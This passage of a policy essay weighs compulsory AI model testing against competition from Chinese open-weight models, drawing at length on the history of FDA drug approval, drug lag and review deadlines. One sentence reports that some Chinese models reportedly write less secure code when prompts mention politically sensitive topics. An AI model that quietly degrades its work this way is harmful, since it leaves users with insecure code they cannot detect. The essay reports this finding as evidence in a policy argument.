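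That would be a real loss, but a small one compared with the effect of a fiftyfold price difference. One in ten is a guess and probably too high, since a company that can't wait could also use the previous American model or a competitor's new one. It would be too low if Chinese models had nearly caught up in the kind of work the company does.

Customers can also become locked in more slowly. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China gives the weights away to sell everything around them, so that customers come to depend on the whole package. The House report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy describing a similar plan. Countries without their own cloud companies are more exposed to this than Airbnb, which runs Qwen on American servers. The plan relies on low prices over many years, so American developers would have to compete on price to defeat it, with or without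 a review.

### Whether testing wins customers

Supporters of testing reply that a tested model should sell better because cautious buyers will trust it more. Some buyers have reason to want tests. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics. A tester could catch this problem, which an ordinary customer would be unlikely to notice. Chinese models are also nearly absent from American patents, which may mean that companies are wary of them once lawyers are involved.

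But there is little sign so far that testing increases sales. Regulated industries, which have the most to fear from a bad model, use open-weight models more than other industries do, so they seem to value control over data at least as much as a developer's safety checks. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

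Buyers also can't put much trust in a test they know nothing about. When a campaign group sued to see the records on the government's review framework, officials withheld all 60 pages, including the seven-page framework. The chairs want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. If it published the results alongside those for American models, a bank choosing between Claude and Qwen could compare test results as well as prices.

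## What studies of slow drug approval found

Compulsory AI testing is too new for anyone to have measured its long-run effect on a country's position, but drug testing has a much longer record. In the 1970s, critics of the FDA argued that its strict rules had made the United States fall behind other countries in new medicines, and researchers have had half a century to test that claim. They use the term "drug lag" for how much later a medicine became available in the United States than elsewhere. People on both sides of the AI dispute have compared AI testing to drug approval, including Hassett, who suggested licensing AI models like medicines, and Sacks, who warned against it.

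### The law of 1962

From 1938, an American company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency didn't reject the application within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. Then thalidomide, which the FDA had not approved, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, almost all of them in Europe. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which also required companies to prove that a drug worked, gave the FDA power over trials in humans, and effectively ended automatic approval after 60 days. Wardell and Lasagna point out in *Regulation and Drug Development* that the new requirements would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide.

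Approval then became much slower. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, put the average time at seven months in 1962 and 27 months after 1967, though they call the data crude. The number of new compounds introduced in the United States by American companies and their foreign competitors also fell, from 233 in 1957 to 1961 to 76 in 1967 to 1971.

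### Comparing America with Britain

Britain reacted more mildly to thalidomide than the United States did. In 1963 it began checking the safety of drugs before sale, but it didn't require formal proof that they worked until 1971. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, therefore used Britain as a comparison and listed the new drugs that reached each country from 1962 to 1971. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), he reported that nearly four times as many had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries on different dates, about twice as many came to Britain first as came to the United States first.

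The lag varied widely by type of medicine. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. The United States was the 56th country to get cromolyn sodium, an asthma drug, and the 51st to get rifampin, a tuberculosis drug. For cancer, however, Wardell and Lasagna found that the United States and Britain each had about the same number of drugs that the other lacked, and that none stood out as especially good or bad.

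A count of drugs doesn't show whether anyone was worse off without them, so Wardell and Lasagna tried to estimate deaths. Britain approved a safer type of sleeping pill five years before the United States did, and in those years at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills. In New Zealand, the safer type had grown to a third of all use, so they judged that a third of the American deaths, or about 1,200, were preventable. The estimate is rough, because it assumes that American doctors would have switched as readily as New Zealand's and that a third of the people who died would have been among the patients who switched. But it requires only that the new pill was harder to overdose on, not that it was a great advance.

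### Peltzman's estimate and its baseline

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many new drugs there would have been without the 1962 law. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs followed demand, measured by things such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then projected that relationship forward and found that the actual number of new drugs was far lower than projected. He attributed the whole difference to the law.

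Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, summarises Peltzman's finding that the 1962 law halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one without reducing the proportion that didn't work. He estimated the law's net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. His evidence on quality came from the judgements of hospitals, state assistance agencies and the American Medical Association, which implied that fewer than one new drug in ten was ineffective both before and after 1962. If that is right, the proof of effectiveness that Congress demanded was screening out very few ineffective drugs.

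The weak point of Peltzman's model is its baseline, which included demand but not supply, so anything else that made drugs harder to discover after 1962 counted as an effect of the law. Grabowski and colleagues list several other possible causes. The FDA argued that chemists had already made the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Better toxicology had made safety tests more expensive, and companies might have run those tests without the law to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide had also made doctors and companies wary of new drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA's entire staff had stopped working for a couple of years.

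### Britain as a control

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison to separate these causes. British companies faced the same shortage of easy discoveries, the same advances in toxicology and the same fear of another thalidomide, but a milder law. The researchers measured research productivity, the number of new drugs that a country's laboratories discovered and brought to market at home for a given amount of research spending.

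| New drugs per $10 million of research (1963 dollars) | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 1962–66 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1966–70 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1970–74 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Between the first and third rows, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the causes common to both countries also cut American productivity threefold, the law accounts for the remaining factor of two.

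The paper's regressions make the same comparison more carefully. British productivity fell by about 15 per cent a year in the 1960s, so the main regression assumes that American productivity would have fallen at that rate without the law and measures the extra drop from 1962. The extra drop was 0.85 in logarithms, so the law multiplied the average research cost of a new drug by e^0.85, or 2.3. Other versions gave factors as low as 1.8. By these estimates, the law explains more than a third of the increase in cost over the decade, whereas Peltzman had attributed the entire fall in new drugs to it.

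This design probably understates the effect of regulation, as Grabowski and colleagues intended. Britain had tightened its own rules a little in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American standards, so regulation also caused some of the British decline. When Britain began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1971, its productivity fell by more than half, while America's fell by a quarter. However, the British figures include only two years from before 1962, which is little data for measuring a decline. The study also measured only new drugs per dollar, which leaves out what doctors and patients gained from knowing which drugs worked.

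### How the lag ended

The United States still lagged behind Britain after both countries required proof of effectiveness. *The drug lag* (1989) compared them again for 1977 to 1987, when both had that requirement, and found that Britain got 114 new drugs first and the United States 41. The average lag was 1.9 years in both 1978–82 and 1983–87. So the requirement to prove that a drug works can't have been the only cause. The time officials took to review the evidence must also have mattered, unless the FDA was asking for much more evidence than Britain did.

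In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to speed up the FDA's reviews. Drug companies agreed to pay fees, the FDA used the money to hire reviewers, and in return it accepted deadlines for its decisions. The deadline is six months for drugs that meet an urgent need and, since 1997, ten months for most others. Companies still had to prove that their drugs were effective.

Average approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, credit the user-fee laws with about two-thirds of that fall, or six to seven months. Most of the improvement came in the first five years.

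By the 2010s the United States was approving most new drugs before Europe and Canada. Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Reviews New Drug Applications Faster than European, Canadian Regulators* (2012) summarises a Pew-funded study by Downing, Ross and colleagues at Yale. Of the drugs approved by both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), 64 per cent reached American patients first, by a median of 96 days. Of those approved in both the United States and Canada, 86 per cent reached American patients first, by a median of 355 days. Later studies found a wider gap in review times between America and Europe. PharmTech's *Study Compares Regulatory Review at FDA with EMA* (2017) covers approvals from 2011 to 2015, *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* covers approvals from 2019 to 2021, and *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication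 of Pivotal Registration Trials* covers cancer drugs from 2010 to 2019.

| Median time from application to approval | FDA | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Study published in 2012 | 322 days | 366 days |
| Approvals in 2011–15 | 306 days | 383 days |
| Approvals in 2019–21 | 244 days | 428 days |
| Cancer drugs, 2010–19 | 200 days | 426 days |

These figures count time only from when the company applies. Gaffney (2012), in *Researchers*, reports the objection that the FDA's own measure leaves out much of the time a product takes to get approved. The Yale study also didn't cover the years of trials before an application, so a country could have fast reviews and still require the longest trials in the world. But patients did get most drugs sooner in America, which fast reviews alone would not achieve. Companies also sent 64 of 89 cancer drug applications to the FDA before the EMA, though usually only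 a few weeks earlier.

The Swiss comparison also shows that most of Europe's delay came from procedure rather than more thorough checking. European approvals took six months longer overall, but the scientific assessment took only about five weeks longer, with a median of 218 days at the EMA and 184 at the FDA. Every European application went through more than one round of assessment, with the company answering questions in between, while fewer than one in ten American applications did. The European Commission then took another 57 days to make the decision official.

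### Whether faster approval was worth it

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales and review times to estimate how much patients gained from the user-fee laws. They valued earlier access at 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years of life. That upper limit assumes that the faster process was responsible for every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

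Even the highest estimate of the harm may be too low, because it relied on voluntary reports to the FDA, and most people who suffer a side effect never file one. The arthritis drug Vioxx was sold from 1999 until 2004, when it was withdrawn after researchers found that it caused heart attacks. The voluntary reports implied about 1,300 deaths. A study of Californian patients implied 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks across the country, about 44 per cent of them fatal. At the 16 years of life per death that Philipson and colleagues assumed, Vioxx alone would have accounted for more than 600,000 lost years of life, at least twice the highest estimate of the gain from faster approval.

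An FDA official dismissed the Californian estimate as a mathematical model built on assumptions, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. But the dispute shows that when harm is rare and very large, a single mistake can outweigh the benefit of many years of faster decisions, so the result of the calculation depends on how accurately the worst case is estimated.

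A separate dispute is over whether review deadlines make approved drugs less safe. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn linked approvals just before a deadline to later safety problems, and FDA officials disputed their findings. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) revisited the question with data covering more years. It found that the FDA's decisions clustered shortly before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then were more likely to have serious problems afterwards, including withdrawals and severe safety warnings. The paper suggests that reviewers ran out of time for the last stage of their work, when they settle a drug's warning label and decide how to manage its risks.

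Another possible explanation is that drugs with doubtful evidence take longer to review and are also more likely to cause trouble later. They would then reach the deadline because they were risky, and the deadline would have done no harm. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching similar drugs. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors and that its data contained clear errors. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA and had also taken part in the earlier exchange, so neither side was new to the dispute. The bunching of decisions is easier to accept than the claim that it harmed patients.

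More recent work supports faster approval when the need is urgent. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This example suggests that regulators can move fast when everyone can see the harm from delay.

### What the history supports in the AI dispute

The history of the 1962 law gives Sacks some support. The old 60-day rule was much like the 30-day AI review that Trump signed in June 2026, since both let a company go ahead if the government did nothing in time. After Congress removed that default and required a new kind of proof, approval times nearly quadrupled within about five years. This is a precedent for the fear that a short, voluntary AI review will grow into a long, compulsory one. It also supports keeping a time limit as a safeguard, because the drug delays grew after the limit was removed and shrank after Congress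 brought deadlines back. Even under the old limit, though, drugs took an average of seven months in 1962, presumably because officials could reject an application and wait for a better one.

The people harmed by a delay are hard to see in both medicine and AI. Wardell and Lasagna observed that a new drug that killed as many people as the old sleeping pills did would count as a major disaster, while deaths from failing to introduce a better one had "gone unremarked". A hospital that gets hacked will probably never find out that a model still under review would have caught the intruder. Supporters of AI testing should count such losses even if China gains nothing from them. The losses are likely to be smaller than in medicine, because the hospital can still use last month's model, whereas a patient whose tuberculosis resisted the older drugs had little else to take.

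This invisibility also affects how regulators behave. An official who approves a dangerous drug will face angry hearings, and one who delays a good drug usually won't, so waiting is safer for the official. Carpenter and colleagues add that deadlines make delays visible. Everyone notices a missed deadline at once, and the agency may lose funding for it, while the harm from a hasty decision emerges slowly, if at all. An AI testing body with no deadline would therefore tend to be too slow, and one with a strict deadline and too few staff might rush to approve its hardest cases on the last day.

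User fees can reduce both problems by paying for more reviewers, who can do the same work in less time. If developers paid $5 million per frontier model, about 21 times Wilson's 2024 estimate for a good set of evaluations, a company with four models a year would pay $20 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Money should also shorten AI tests more than drug tests. Drug testers have to wait for patients to get better or worse, but AI testers can run many copies of a model at once if they have the chips. The main drawback is that an agency that depends on fees from the companies it reviews has a reason to please them.

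### Where the comparison breaks down

In one respect, a federal AI review would be worse for American companies than the drug lag was. FDA rules apply to every company that sells drugs in the United States, so a British company that wanted American customers waited in the same queue as an American one. American companies could meanwhile sell in Britain, and after 1962 they increasingly launched their drugs there first. American patients lost the most. But an American AI developer that accepts a federal review holds its model back from customers everywhere, while a Chinese developer that stays out of the scheme doesn't wait at all.

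Even so, the American drug industry kept its position through a lag of more than twenty years. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) lists the 15 companies with the most new drugs approved from 2013 to 2023. Eight are based in the United States and two in Britain, where patients had long got new drugs sooner. The United States has about five times Britain's population, so Britain hasn't done badly, and high American drug prices and public research money probably helped the industry more than any approval rule did. But the history includes no example of a country that lost an industry to its rivals because it tested products carefully.

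Patents may explain part of that. A drug company that waited two extra years for approval lost two years of protected sales, but no rival could legally copy its compound in the meantime. An AI developer has no such protection against a rival that builds an equally good model by its own methods. The drug lag of 1.9 years was also far longer than any AI review that Washington has considered, but it was only about a tenth of a 20-year patent. Thirty days is a larger share, 14 per cent, of a seven-month lead. However, a release delay of fixed length doesn't grow with each new model unless it also slows development.

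Drug approval and AI testing also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. Critics of the FDA often argue that patients should be free to take more risk. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites a calculation that regulators should accept roughly a one-in-four chance of approving a useless drug for pancreatic cancer, rather than the usual 2.5 per cent, because the patients will otherwise die. That argument is strong when the person taking the risk may also benefit, but much weaker for an AI model that can break into computer networks, since the victims may never have used it or agreed to the risk.

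Daniel Carpenter, who led the deadline studies, and Carson Ezell argue in a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?*, that drug-style approval, applied simply, would fit frontier AI poorly. Among their reasons are that harm from AI can spread beyond the user, that nobody can yet put reliable odds on the worst outcomes, and that the product under review is hard to define. An approved pill stays the same for decades, whereas a developer may update its model every few weeks, and customers can connect it to tools that the testers never saw. A testing law would have to specify which changes need a new review, and that choice could affect the total delay more than the number of days allowed for each review.
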